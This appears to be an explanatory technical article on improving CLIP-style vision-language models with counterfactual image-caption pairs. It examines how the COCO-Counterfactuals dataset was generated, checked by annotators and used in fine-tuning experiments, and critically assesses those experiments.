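# Counterfactual image edits for training contrastive vision-language models such as CLIP

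## How CLIP compares images with captions, and what a counterfactual pair is

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is an OpenAI model that scores how well a caption matches an image. An image encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, or vector, and a text encoder turns the caption into a vector of the same length. Training gives matching images and captions similar vectors. CLIP is the best known of the models with this design, which are called contrastive vision-language models. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Engineers use such models to search photographs by text, to label pictures without training on those labels, and as components of image generators.

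The scores often fail to reflect a small change that alters the meaning. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) took short, correct descriptions of photographs from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned everyday scenes, and added one plausible but wrong detail to each. CLIP scored the correct description higher than the altered one in only 40.6% of comparisons, while guessing would get 50%. SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same family, reached 54.6%.

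One remedy is to train on counterfactual pairs. A counterfactual pair is two image-caption pairs that are alike except for one altered element. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (Le, Lal and Howard, 2023) presents a dataset of such pairs, also called COCO-Counterfactuals. In one example, a small child lounges with a remote in his hand. In the altered version, the child holds a toy, one word of the caption differs, and the rest of the picture stays as close to the original as the method allows.

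### Two encoders and one loss

Both encoders scale their output vectors to length 1. The similarity of an image and a caption is the dot product of their vectors, which equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Even good matches rarely score near 1, because image vectors and caption vectors tend to cluster in separate regions of the shared space. A caption's score matters relative to the scores of the alternatives.

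Training works on batches. From a batch of N image-caption pairs, CLIP computes all N × N similarities and has to pick out the N true pairings. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot t_j/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot t_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_j\cdot t_i/\tau)}\right]$$

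Here $v_i$ is the vector of image $i$, $t_i$ is the vector of its caption, the dot is the dot product, log is the natural logarithm, and $\tau$ (tau) is the temperature, a positive number that controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The index $j$ runs over everything in the batch. The first fraction is the right caption's share of the total when image $i$ is compared with all N captions, and the second is the right image's share when caption $i$ is compared with all N images. A share of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and smaller shares add more. The loss is called symmetric because it covers both directions.

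CLIP learns the temperature $\tau$ along with its other parameters. Radford and colleagues started it at 0.07 and capped the similarity multiplier, $1/\tau$, at 100, so $\tau$ cannot fall below 0.01. Training with many hard alternatives can push it to that limit quickly. When Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) added artificial ones in *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?*, the multiplier reached 100 within half a pass through the data.

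### What a counterfactual caption adds

Take an invented case at a temperature of 0.01. The photograph shows the child with the remote. The right caption scores 0.30, a random caption about a bus scores 0.10, and the counterfactual caption, with the toy, scores 0.28. Dividing by the temperature gives 30, 10 and 28. For this image, the caption-choosing half of the loss is

$$\log(1+e^{-20})\approx 0.000000002 \quad\text{against the bus caption alone,}$$

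$$\log(1+e^{-20}+e^{-2})\approx 0.127 \quad\text{with the toy caption added.}$$

So the loss rises from about 2 billionths to about 0.127. Adding more random captions to the batch raises it far less. CLIP's original batches held 32,768 pairs, and if all 32,767 wrong captions scored 0.10, the loss would be only about 0.00007. Real batches contain a few closer captions, but chance determines which ones.

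The derivative of the loss shows what the model learns from this. Write $\mathcal{L}_i$ for the caption-choosing term of image $i$ and $p_j$ for the share that caption $j$ takes. Then, leaving aside the rescaling to length 1,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial v_i}=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j\neq i}p_j\,(t_j-t_i)$$

Each training step moves the image vector towards the right caption and away from each wrong one in proportion to that caption's share. The bus caption's share is about 2 in a billion and the toy caption's is 0.119, so almost all of the push comes from the toy caption. The direction of that push is the difference between the vectors of the right caption and the toy caption, which both mention the child, the lounging and the hand. Subtracting one vector from the other cancels whatever they have in common and leaves the effect of the altered word.

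The size of the contrast in this example depends on the temperature. At 0.07, the same three scores give a loss of about 0.06 without the toy caption and 0.59 with it, so adding the caption raises the loss by a factor of about ten instead of tens of millions. Training also pushes the image away from the toy caption just as strongly when that caption is wrongly labeled as a mismatch, for example because the object in the child's hand could pass for a toy.

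Both members of a pair should share a batch because the denominators in the loss include only comparisons within that batch. If the remote pair and the toy pair land in different batches, each image is compared mostly with captions about unrelated things, such as buses and kitchens. Both losses are then close to zero, and the edited pair is no more useful than two ordinary training examples. Random shuffling nearly always separates the two. With 30,000 pairs and batches of 128, both members of a given pair land in the same batch about 0.4% of the time.

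When the partners do share a batch, each image has two similar captions and each caption has two similar images. The half of the loss that matches captions to images then pushes the caption vector along the difference between the two image vectors. If the images differ in the background and the child's face as well as in the object, those differences also affect the push. This is the reason for editing an image, which is meant to change one part and leave the rest alone, instead of making a new image for each caption.

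### How researchers measure the result

Search performance is usually measured by recall at K (R@K), the share of queries for which a correct match is among the K highest-ranked results. The query can be an image, for which the model ranks captions (text retrieval), or a caption, for which it ranks images (image retrieval). *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) reports that ViT-B/32, a small and widely used version of CLIP, reached an R@1 of 50.3% in text retrieval and 30.1% in image retrieval on the 5,000 MS-COCO test images.

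CLIP can use the same comparison between images and text for zero-shot classification, which means classifying images without training on that classification task. The user writes a description for each class, such as "A photo of a dog", and the model assigns each image to the description it matches best. Radford and colleagues' best model labelled 76.2% of images correctly this way on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes.

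Neither measure necessarily poses a close call, since most of the alternatives are plainly wrong. For close calls there are the three scores of Winoground, a test of 400 hand-made items by Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*. Each item has two images and two captions made of the same words in a different order, such as plants surrounding a lightbulb and a lightbulb surrounding plants. Let $s(C, I)$ be the model's score for caption $C$ and image $I$, with $C_0$ belonging to $I_0$ and $C_1$ to $I_1$. An item counts towards

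- the **text score** if the model chooses the right caption for each image: $s(C_0,I_0)>s(C_1,I_0)$ and $s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_0,I_1)$;
- the **image score** if it chooses the right image for each caption: $s(C_0,I_0)>s(C_0,I_1)$ and $s(C_1,I_1)>s(C_1,I_0)$;
- the **group score** if all four inequalities hold.

Random scores satisfy two separate comparisons a quarter of the time, so chance is 25% for text and 25% for image. The group score requires both correct pairings to outscore both incorrect ones. Of the six ways to choose which two of the four scores come out on top, one qualifies, and chance is therefore 1/6, or 16.67%. (The names are not entirely stable. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, call the text score the image score and the other way round.)

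Crowd workers scored 89.5% on text, 88.5% on image and 85.5% on group, while CLIP scored 30.75%, 10.50% and 8.00%. Larger models and newer training have helped less than one might expect. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) reports 38.75%, 17.00% and 13.25% for the large version of SigLIP 2, so its group score is still below chance. A model can score below chance if it favours one image whichever caption it is given, and Thrush and colleagues suspect this happens with items whose two photographs come from the same series.

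Models can score low on Winoground for different reasons, however. Some items require knowledge of idioms or common sense, and the two photographs in an item often differ in many ways at once. The same three scores can be computed for any set of counterfactual pairs, whose images differ in fewer ways.

### From edited text to edited images

The idea of training on minimal edits came from work on text. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) used examples that people had rewritten to change the correct label and little else. One of the tasks was inference, in which a classifier decides how a second sentence, the hypothesis, relates to a first, the premise. Many classifiers had learned to rely on a shortcut, since the wording of the hypothesis was often enough to predict the label. A network that read only the hypothesis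 reached 69% accuracy on the standard test. Retraining on the original and revised examples together cut that to 44%, because the revised data could pair the same hypothesis with different premises and give it a different label each time.

Training on rewrites made a classifier that read both sentences more accurate on rewritten test items but less accurate on the original ones. Trained on 8,300 examples that included rewrites, it scored 67.1% on the rewritten items, compared with 55.4% when trained on 8,300 ordinary examples and 64.3% when trained on 500,000. On the original items it scored 73.5%, compared with 77.8% for the same amount of ordinary data. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer one reason why such data can disappoint. Their model separates the features that ought to decide a label from those that merely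 accompany it, and an ideal edit changes only the former. But when several features matter and the editors change just a few of them, the classifier can learn to rely too much on those few. The same concern applies to images and captions, where pairs that only swap one object for another may teach little about colour, number or position.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues introduced edited captions for CLIP. To find out why its weakness had gone unnoticed, they first shuffled the words of every caption in the MS-COCO retrieval test. CLIP's R@1 for text retrieval fell from 50.3% to 34.1%. It lost about a third of its correct answers, so "marginal", their description of losses of this kind, understates the drop for CLIP. But CLIP still found the right caption among those of 5,000 images about a third of the time without usable word order, which shows that knowing which objects a caption mentions is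 often enough to match it to its image. A contrastive loss on random batches also rewards matching objects while ignoring word order.

The ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order) benchmark tests whether a model can tell an image's correct caption from one or more rearranged versions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". It has more than 50,000 cases. NegCLIP, the proposed remedy, adds rearranged captions to training. For every caption in the batch, a program swaps two nouns, adjectives, verb phrases or similar elements. In a batch of N images, the model must then match each image to its caption among 2N candidates instead of N. The false captions are hard negatives, which are wrong answers that closely resemble the right one. The caption-to-image loss leaves them out because they have no matching images. NegCLIP also adds similar real photographs from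 the dataset to each batch, with their own captions, but the ways they differ from the original photographs aren't controlled.

To separate the effect of the hard negatives from that of extra training on MS-COCO, Yuksekgonul and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP (trained the finished model further) without the hard negatives. On relations, accuracy was 59% for CLIP, 63% with plain fine-tuning and 81% for NegCLIP. On word order in MS-COCO captions, plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 46% to 36%, while NegCLIP reached 86%. NegCLIP did slightly worse on two other tests. Its ImageNet accuracy was 72%, compared with 75% for CLIP, and its text retrieval score on MS-COCO was 56%, three points below plain fine-tuning.

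Much of that gain depended on how the false captions were made. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two text-only programs, one that rates a sentence's plausibility and one that checks its grammar. When used to pick the better caption, they beat all 17 CLIP models in the comparison on 9 of 10 existing test tasks. A caption in which grass eats a horse, for example, can be rejected as implausible without the image.

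SugarCrepe, their replacement test, has 7,512 items. ChatGPT wrote fluent and sensible false captions, people removed those that happened to fit the image, and a final selection step balanced the set so that neither plausibility nor grammar points to the right answer. Each item still has only one image. (A successor, SugarCrepe++, adds a correct caption in different words.) Hsieh and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP with rule-made false captions and compared its accuracy on false captions of the old sort and on their own:

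| Model | Old rules: word replaced | Old rules: words swapped | SugarCrepe: replaced | SugarCrepe: swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, plain fine-tuning | 77.1% | 68.8% | 84.8% | 70.8% |
| NegCLIP, trained on replaced words | 94.5% | 90.0% | 88.3% | 74.9% |
| NegCLIP, trained on swapped words | 82.9% | 94.5% | 85.5% | 76.2% |
| People | 95.3% | 100% | 98.7% | 99.5% |

Training on captions with replaced words raised scores by 17 points on older replacement tests, but by less than 4 on SugarCrepe's. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly learned to spot badly written captions. Some of the improvement does seem real, since a gain of 4 or 5 points on swaps remains on SugarCrepe. But SugarCrepe removes only the two giveaways that its creators measured, and a text encoder could exploit others.

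Better writing does not fully solve the problem. A false caption with no image of its own is wrong every time it appears, so a model can lower its loss by learning any regularity in how such captions read. A counterfactual pair prevents this by giving the altered caption an altered image. The toy caption is now wrong for one picture and right for the other, much as a hypothesis in the revised text data carried two labels. A model that ignored the image when scoring captions would gain on one picture exactly what it lost on the other. Its text score would be zero, because no fixed pair of scores can satisfy both inequalities. The altered image also serves as a hard negative for the image-choosing half of the loss, which NegCLIP lacked. Winoground suggests that CLIP is weaker at choosing images than at choosing captions.

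A short program can swap two words in a caption, but Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024) point out in *VisMin* that making the matching image is very hard, and that neighbouring photographs from a dataset often differ too much or too little. Le and colleagues note that searching for ready-made pairs also fails, because natural photographs vary enormously even when their captions are identical. Making such pairs in large numbers became practical only with image generators that accept text.

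### Three kinds of test

A model trained on counterfactual pairs can improve in quite different senses, depending on where the test data comes from.

A held-out counterfactual test uses edited pairs made by the same process as the training pairs but not used in training. It is the most direct measure of whether the model learned the distinction the pairs were built to teach. It is also the easiest test to pass for the wrong reasons, because the same caption-writing program and image generator produced both the training and test pairs. If one picture in each pair is a real photograph and the other is an edit, a model could in principle pass the test by matching traces of editing in the picture with machine-made wording in the caption.

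A test on the source dataset uses unedited examples from the collection that supplied the training captions or photographs, such as the MS-COCO test images for pairs built from MS-COCO. It measures whether counterfactual training has made the model better or worse at ordinary retrieval. Le and colleagues call both this test and the held-out counterfactual test "in-domain", although a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

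An out-of-distribution test uses data from a different source than the training data. For a model trained on MS-COCO, such tests include Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, and classification sets such as ImageNet. A gain on these tests cannot come from familiarity with the generator or the source captions.

A benchmark can be out-of-distribution without being difficult, though. Flickr30k retrieval is out-of-distribution but rarely requires a close reading of the captions. CLIP's R@1 for finding captions there was 78.4% with the words in order and still 58.7% with every word shuffled. Winoground is also out-of-distribution, but all of its examples require distinguishing between close alternatives. A higher R@1 on Flickr30k after training on counterfactual pairs therefore suggests better general matching, but is only weak evidence that the model can now tell a remote from a toy.

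## COCO-Counterfactuals: how the edited pairs are made and checked

Le and colleagues at Intel Labs made the remote and toy pictures without a human editor. Their program changes one noun in a caption, generates an image for each version, and keeps the best of 100 attempts. It doesn't use the photograph that the caption originally described, so it can run on any collection of captions, even one without images.

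### Changing one noun

The example begins with the MS-COCO caption "A small child lounges with a remote in his hand," which has three nouns: child, remote and hand. The program hides one noun at a time, and RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, supplies the ten most likely replacements for each, giving 30 candidate captions. The program drops any candidate whose new word is not a noun, and it never changes verbs or adjectives.

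A second model turns the original sentence and each candidate into sentence vectors. The program keeps candidates whose cosine similarity to the original is between 0.8 and 0.91. Candidates below that range differ too much from the original, while those above it may mean nearly the same thing. Le and colleagues chose these limits by experiment.

GPT-2, an older language model that predicts text piece by piece, then scores the remaining candidates by perplexity. For a caption made of the tokens (words or parts of words) $w_1$ to $w_n$,

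$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log p(w_k\mid w_1,\ldots,w_{k-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that GPT-2 assigns to each token, given the ones before it. Fluent, predictable captions have low perplexity. The program keeps the candidate with the lowest value, which here is the caption with the toy. In other examples, Le and colleagues show a glass of milk that became a glass of water, a paper next to a dog that became a book, and the kitchen of a restaurant that became the kitchen of a house.

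The fluency step helps prevent implausible captions, such as one in which grass eats a horse, that would reveal which caption was altered. But it may also make some altered captions seem more plausible than the originals to a text-only program. RoBERTa proposes words that are likely in context and GPT-2 picks the most likely caption among the results, while the person who wrote the original described whatever was in the photograph, however unusual. SugarCrepe's creators balanced their dataset against this clue and the Intel program does not, but the clue is less useful when both captions have an image.

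### Generating two images with the same layout

The images come from Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a caption. A small change in the caption can change the whole picture. If Stable Diffusion simply receives the remote caption and then the toy caption, the child's face, posture and clothes may all differ, and so may the background. Starting both images from the same noise does not solve this. When Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) tried it with "lemon cake" and "pumpkin cake" in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, they got two cakes with completely different shapes.

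Their method, Prompt-to-Prompt, intervenes in the layers where the caption influences the picture. At each step, such a layer computes

$$M=\text{Softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The matrix $Q$ comes from the unfinished image, $K$ comes from the caption, and $d$ is the dimension of their vectors. The result, $M$, is the attention map, whose entry $M_{ij}$ is the weight of the caption's $j$-th token at the $i$-th position in the image. The layer's output is $MV$, where $V$ is a second matrix computed from the caption that holds the content each token contributes. The map therefore determines where in the image each token takes effect.

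To swap a word, Prompt-to-Prompt generates both images in parallel from the same noise. At each step it replaces the second image's attention map with the first image's, while $V$ still comes from the altered caption. The positions that gave weight to "remote" now give the same weight to "toy", and the rest of the layout carries over.

Sharing the maps at every step can make the second image too similar to the first. When Hertz and colleagues changed "bicycle" to "car" in a caption and shared the maps throughout, the picture still showed a bicycle. They recommend sharing the maps only during the early steps, because those steps determine the overall composition.

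Le and colleagues used a variant of this method, reusing code that Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022) wrote for *InstructPix2Pix* to make before-and-after pictures for training an image editor. The code shares self-attention maps between the two images. These maps record how much each part of an image draws on its other parts. Because the code doesn't share the maps that link image positions to words, it can treat every kind of caption change in the same way. A number $p$ sets the fraction of steps in which the two images share maps. Both images also receive the same random noise, at the start and during generation.

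Using a real photograph as the first image would have been harder, because Prompt-to-Prompt needs the attention maps produced when that image is generated. To get them for a photograph, someone must first find noise from which the generator would reproduce it, and Hertz and colleagues found that the reproduction was often inaccurate. VisMin, a later dataset, edits photographs by repainting selected regions. Because both images in a COCO-Counterfactuals pair are synthetic, a model cannot tell them apart by detecting which one is a real photograph, but both contain the generator's faults.

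### Choosing one pair out of 100

The best value of $p$ depends on the edit. Replacing a remote with a toy requires only a local change, while turning a kitchen into a field requires a new background and therefore less sharing. Brooks and colleagues found it difficult to predict the right value from the captions, so they generated 100 image pairs for each caption pair, each with a random $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9, and used CLIP to select among them. Le and colleagues did the same.

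Two initial filters require each image to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with its own caption, and the two images to have a similarity of at least 0.7 with each other. The caption threshold is so low that an image could pass even if the edit had failed entirely. In the invented example from the previous section, the picture of the child with the remote scored 0.28 with the toy caption.

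The ranking by directional similarity is the step that checks the edit itself. Write $C_0$ and $I_0$ for the original caption and its image, $C_1$ and $I_1$ for the altered ones, and $E_T$ and $E_I$ for CLIP's text and image encoders. Then

$$\text{CLIP}_{\text{dir}}=\frac{\big(E_T(C_1)-E_T(C_0)\big)\cdot\big(E_I(I_1)-E_I(I_0)\big)}{\lVert E_T(C_1)-E_T(C_0)\rVert\;\lVert E_I(I_1)-E_I(I_0)\rVert}$$

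CLIP directional similarity is the cosine of the angle between the change in the caption vector and the change in the image vector. It is high when the two vectors change in similar directions.

The measure comes from *StyleGAN-NADA* (Gal, Patashnik and colleagues, 2021), which retrains an image generator, for example from dogs to cats, using only a text description. When the generator was rewarded only for a high CLIP score with the target text, it learned to add tiny pixel patterns that raised the score without making the image match the text. Rewarding the direction of change was harder to exploit, because the same trick would have to work from many different starting images.

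Multiplying out the numerator shows what the ranking favours. With vectors of length 1, and with $s$ again standing for CLIP's score, the numerator equals

$$s(C_0,I_0)+s(C_1,I_1)-s(C_1,I_0)-s(C_0,I_1)$$

which is the total for the two correct pairings minus the total for the two incorrect ones. Suppose the remote image scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.28 with the toy caption, and the toy image scores 0.29 with its own caption and 0.27 with the remote caption. The numerator is 0.04. If the two captions have a similarity of 0.9 and the two images a similarity of 0.8, the directional similarity is about 0.14. A second candidate with the same four scores, but with images that have a similarity of 0.95, reaches about 0.28 and ranks higher. A new face or background makes the image vector move further without moving it in the caption's direction, so the denominator penalises such changes.

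The process started with the 25,014 captions of the 5,000 images in MS-COCO's 2017 validation set. The program found an acceptable altered caption for 24,508 of them. It then generated 2.45 million candidate image pairs, which took about three days on a computing cluster. At least one candidate passed the filters for 17,410 of the caption pairs (71%), so the finished dataset has that many counterfactual pairs and 34,820 images.

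### What human annotators found

Professional annotators checked all 34,820 images. For each image, they chose whether the original or the altered caption described it better, or answered "both" or "neither". Three annotators labelled each image in a tenth of the set, and one labelled each of the rest.

| Images | Right caption | Wrong caption | Neither | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made from original captions | 79.10% | 8.16% | 10.18% | 2.56% |
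| Made from altered captions | 67.27% | 18.43% | 10.74% | 3.56% |
| All | 73.18% | 13.30% | 10.46% | 3.06% |

Annotators picked the wrong caption more than twice as often for images made from altered captions as for images made from the original ones. Le and colleagues suggest that this is because the shared attention maps keep the second image close to the first, which can exclude details that its caption requires. For example, a failed edit can pair a caption about a toy with an image of a remote.

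These percentages count single images, but a counterfactual pair needs both images to match their captions. With match rates of 79.10% for the first images and 67.27% for the second, both images match in 46% to 67% of pairs. The remaining 33% to 54% contain at least one image that an annotator did not match to its caption.

Not every such case is a bad picture. The annotators agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74 on the images that three of them labelled (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But they worked fast. The study took 218 hours, which comes to about 19 seconds per label. Le and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 images that had not received the right caption, counting "both" and "neither" as errors, and sorted them by cause:

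| Cause | Images |
|---|---|
| A subject or object is missing | 27 |
| A finer detail is missing | 23 |
| One altered word includes the other, such as "kids" and "girls" | 15 |
| The annotator made a mistake | 15 |
| The spatial arrangement is wrong | 7 |
| The number of objects is wrong | 6 |
| Both altered subjects appear in the image | 4 |
| An attribute, such as a colour, is on the wrong object | 3 |

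Missing content, wrong arrangements, wrong numbers and misplaced attributes make up 66 of the 100, all known weaknesses of image generators. These errors often leave the edit intact. In one pair, a cat walks through a kitchen in one image and a field in the other, "by a eating tray" in both captions. Neither image has a tray, but the change from kitchen to field is correct. In another pair, a man in one image and a kid in the other play a video game in a "dirty room" that doesn't look dirty. This pair can still teach a model the difference between a man and a kid, but it also links "dirty" to a clean room.

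A different problem arises when the original and replacement words overlap in meaning. If "two kids" becomes "two girls", the original caption also fits the second image. Le and colleagues still count this as a valid pair because the altered caption does not fit the original image. However, training treats the original caption as a wrong match for the second image.

Edits to people went wrong most often. Le and colleagues counted 4,117 image-caption pairs in which the altered word was on a list of words for people, and 1,864 of these, or 45.3%, were errors (the paper prints 44.3%, which does not match its own counts). The same figures imply an error rate of about 24% for the rest of the dataset.

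Le and colleagues conclude that their method has more trouble generating people, but their list of the 20 most frequent swaps among the errors points at least as much to the choice of words. Nineteen of these swaps involve people and account for 905 errors. Only 54 of those errors are swaps between "man" and "woman". Another 346 change an adult into a child or the reverse, led by "woman" to "girl" with 126 and "man" to "boy" with 125, and it can be hard to judge from a picture which word fits better. Most of the remaining 505 pair a general word with a narrower one, such as "person" and "man". The instructions told annotators to prefer the more descriptive caption when both were valid. If the generator drew a man for "person", an annotator following the instructions would choose "man", and the image would count as an error even though it fit its caption. The list does not show how common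 each swap is in the whole dataset, so it is not enough to determine how much each explanation contributes. Le and colleagues propose using a dictionary of word relations to rule out swaps in which one word's meaning includes the other's.

*See or Guess* (2024), an image captioning paper that used the dataset as an additional test, also criticizes the images. It says the samples are of limited quality and the dataset lacks "reasonable object associations".

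### How other models score on the set

Le and colleagues also used the finished dataset to test models that had not been trained on it. CLIP was unsuitable for this test because they had used it to select the images. They kept the candidate with the highest directional similarity, and the numerator of that measure uses the same four scores as the text, image and group scores. The selection therefore favours images that CLIP already matches well. Any positive directional similarity guarantees that CLIP picks the right caption for at least one of the two images.

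The results for CLIP fit this. Its R@1 for text retrieval was 37.65%, a relative drop of 21% from MS-COCO, while its R@5 for image retrieval rose by a relative 7%. Le and colleagues say contamination from the selection step may explain the pattern, and they moved these results to an appendix.

The selection may also affect training. Directional similarity can identify a successful edit only if CLIP's vectors reflect the difference. When they barely reflect a distinction, the ranking of candidates is close to random, even though these are the distinctions for which good training examples would help CLIP most.

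For the main comparison, Le and colleagues tested two other models, FLAVA and BridgeTower, on the full dataset and on the images that annotators had matched to the right caption. The changes in brackets are relative to each model's score on MS-COCO.

| Model | Test images | Text retrieval R@1 | Image retrieval R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAVA | All | 21.28% (−57%) | 37.76% (−16%) |
| FLAVA | Matched by annotators | 26.10% (−47%) | 43.40% (−3%) |
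| BridgeTower | All | 21.72% (−51%) | 17.93% (−47%) |
| BridgeTower | Matched by annotators | 26.36% (−41%) | 21.44% (−37%) |

FLAVA's relative drop of 57% implies that it scored about 49% on MS-COCO and lost about 28 points. Bad images explain at most part of the drop, since text retrieval was still far below the MS-COCO level on images that annotators had approved.

The edits may not explain the rest of the difference, because the models had more captions and images to search on COCO-Counterfactuals. On MS-COCO, they searched 17,410 captions and no more than 5,000 photographs. On COCO-Counterfactuals, they searched 34,820 captions and 34,820 images, and a larger pool contains more wrong answers. Pool size has a large effect on scores. When Le and colleagues tested the same untrained models on just 30% of the counterfactual pairs, FLAVA's text R@1 was 34.40% and BridgeTower's was 35.26%,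 both more than 13 points higher than on the full set. The approved images also form a smaller pool, which would raise scores even if the images were no better.

MS-COCO has about five captions per photograph, and the program made a separate pair of images from each caption it could use. The dataset can therefore contain several pictures of a child with a remote, all made from captions of the same photograph. If a model matches one of these pictures to another's caption, that counts as a miss, even though the match is reasonable and doesn't show that the model confuses a remote with a toy.

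A second test avoids the problem of pool size by comparing only two options at a time. For the altered caption $C_1$ and its image $I_1$, Le and colleagues computed

$$s(C_1,I_1)-s(C_1,I_0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad s(C_1,I_1)-s(C_0,I_1)$$

where $s$ is now the matching score of whichever model is under test. A positive difference means that the model prefers the right image or the right caption. They compared the results with the same differences for randomly chosen MS-COCO photographs and captions. For CLIP, BridgeTower and ViLT, a model that processes image and caption together, the differences were much smaller with counterfactual alternatives than with random ones, and many were negative.

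This is better evidence that close alternatives are hard for these models, and it holds even for CLIP, which the selection favored. But some of the negative differences are not mistakes by the models. The test included images that had failed the human check, and annotators preferred the original caption for 18.43% of the images made from altered captions.

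## COCO-Counterfactuals: what training on the pairs improves

Le and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on their counterfactual pairs, then tested it on matching new pairs and on ordinary retrieval and classification. CLIP improved on most of the tests. But fine-tuning on the same number of unedited MS-COCO examples gave about half the improvement on new counterfactual pairs and more than 90% of the best improvement on ordinary retrieval.

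### Four training sets and 25 seeds

For the ordinary tests, Le and colleagues trained all the weights of ViT-B/32, the small version of CLIP, with its usual loss. They used batches of 128 image-caption pairs and a low learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. They compared four training sets. Each counterfactual pair can supply two image-caption pairs.

| Training set | Real image-caption pairs | Counterfactual image-caption pairs | Total |
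|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 13,928 | 0 | 13,928 |
| Half mix | 6,989 | 6,939 | 13,928 |
| 60% mix | 13,926 | 20,894 | 34,820 |
| 67% mix | 13,931 | 27,853 | 41,784 |

These totals exclude the fifth of the data used to choose each model's best checkpoint. The Intel program made the counterfactuals from the same real captions that appear in the mixes, so a caption can appear twice in a mix, once with its photograph and once with a generated picture.

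The half mix contains more distinct images than the real data, even though the totals are equal. The 13,928 real captions describe at most 5,000 photographs, while each counterfactual caption has its own image. This extra variety could help CLIP whether or not the images come in edited pairs.

Le and colleagues ran each experiment with 25 random seeds. A seed fixes the random elements of a run, such as the order of the training data, so using several shows how much the results vary by chance. They used one-tailed t-tests to check whether each mix beat real data by more than chance would explain. The standard deviations were mostly between 0.1 and 0.5 points, so even a difference of a few tenths of a point can be statistically significant. But all 25 runs used the same test images, so the t-tests don't show whether the difference would hold on other images.

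### How often the two partners met in a batch

The contrast between a remote and a toy enters CLIP's loss directly only if both members of the pair are in the same batch. Le and colleagues' appendix on data preparation and training settings describes no step that keeps partners together. Data preparation had already separated some partners before training began, because 6,939 and 27,853 are both odd, so at least one image in each of those sets had no partner there. If image-caption pairs were assigned individually to training and validation data, about a third of the counterfactual pairs ended up with one member in each.

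Le and colleagues adapted a public training script from Hugging Face. Hugging Face's standard trainer shuffles the training data, according to a reply in the company's forum thread *Does masked language model training script does random shuffle on the dataset?*. Unless they changed this, an image in the half mix had about a 0.9% chance of sharing a batch with its partner, and an image in the 67% mix about 0.3%. In each pass through the data, some 20 to 35 of the thousands of counterfactual pairs would then share a batch.

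These experiments mainly test what happens when CLIP trains on generated images with lightly altered captions, each seen separately from its counterpart. CLIP can still learn from them what a remote and a toy look like. But it rarely compared the two images in a pair directly, which is the purpose of making edited pairs, and this affects how to interpret every result below.

### New counterfactual pairs

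Le and colleagues tested CLIP, BridgeTower and FLAVA on held-out counterfactual pairs. They used 56% of the pairs for training, 14% as a development set and 30% for testing. For comparison, they also trained each model on an equal amount of real MS-COCO data. Each score is the mean of R@1, R@5 and R@10 across text retrieval and image retrieval.

| Model | Before training | Real data | Counterfactuals | Gain from real data | Further gain from counterfactuals |
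|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 71.26 | 77.03 | 83.09 | 5.77 | 6.06 |
| BridgeTower | 55.19 | 66.66 | 76.74 | 11.47 | 10.08 |
| FLAVA | 66.58 | 71.80 | 77.08 | 5.22 | 5.28 |

Ordinary fine-tuning accounts for 49% of CLIP's total gain of 11.83 points, 53% of BridgeTower's gain, and 50% of FLAVA's. (The paper gives FLAVA's total gain as 11.47 points, but its scores show a gain of 10.50. With that correction, the average relative improvement of the three models falls from 24.3% to 23.8%.) The paper doesn't report standard deviations for these scores, but gaps of 5 to 10 points are far larger than the variation between seeds in the other experiments.

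It makes sense that real photographs help on this test, because any training on captions like those in MS-COCO prepares a model for it. Half of the test captions come from MS-COCO, and the rest differ from an MS-COCO caption by one word.

The other half of the gain is harder to interpret because the counterfactual training data differs from the real data in two ways. It includes edited partners, and all its images come from Stable Diffusion, as do all the test images. Le and colleagues could have separated the two effects by training a third group of models on generated images without edited partners, such as one image for each of about 19,500 unrelated captions. If CLIP had also reached 83 points after training on these images, the pairing would have contributed nothing. They did not include such a control, so the models may simply have adapted to the generator's style.

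The ranks give some support to this rival explanation. Learning to tell a remote from a toy can move the right caption up by one place at most, past its partner. That turns second place into first, so it should mainly improve R@1. It improves R@10 only when the right caption was in eleventh place. Yet the share of misses fell proportionally more for R@10 than for R@1. The right caption was missing from CLIP's top ten for 9.34% of images after training on real data and 5.01% after training on counterfactuals, a drop of 46%. The share of images for which the top-ranked caption was wrong fell by only 18%, from 42.83% to 34.97%. For image retrieval, the corresponding drops were 42% and 19%.

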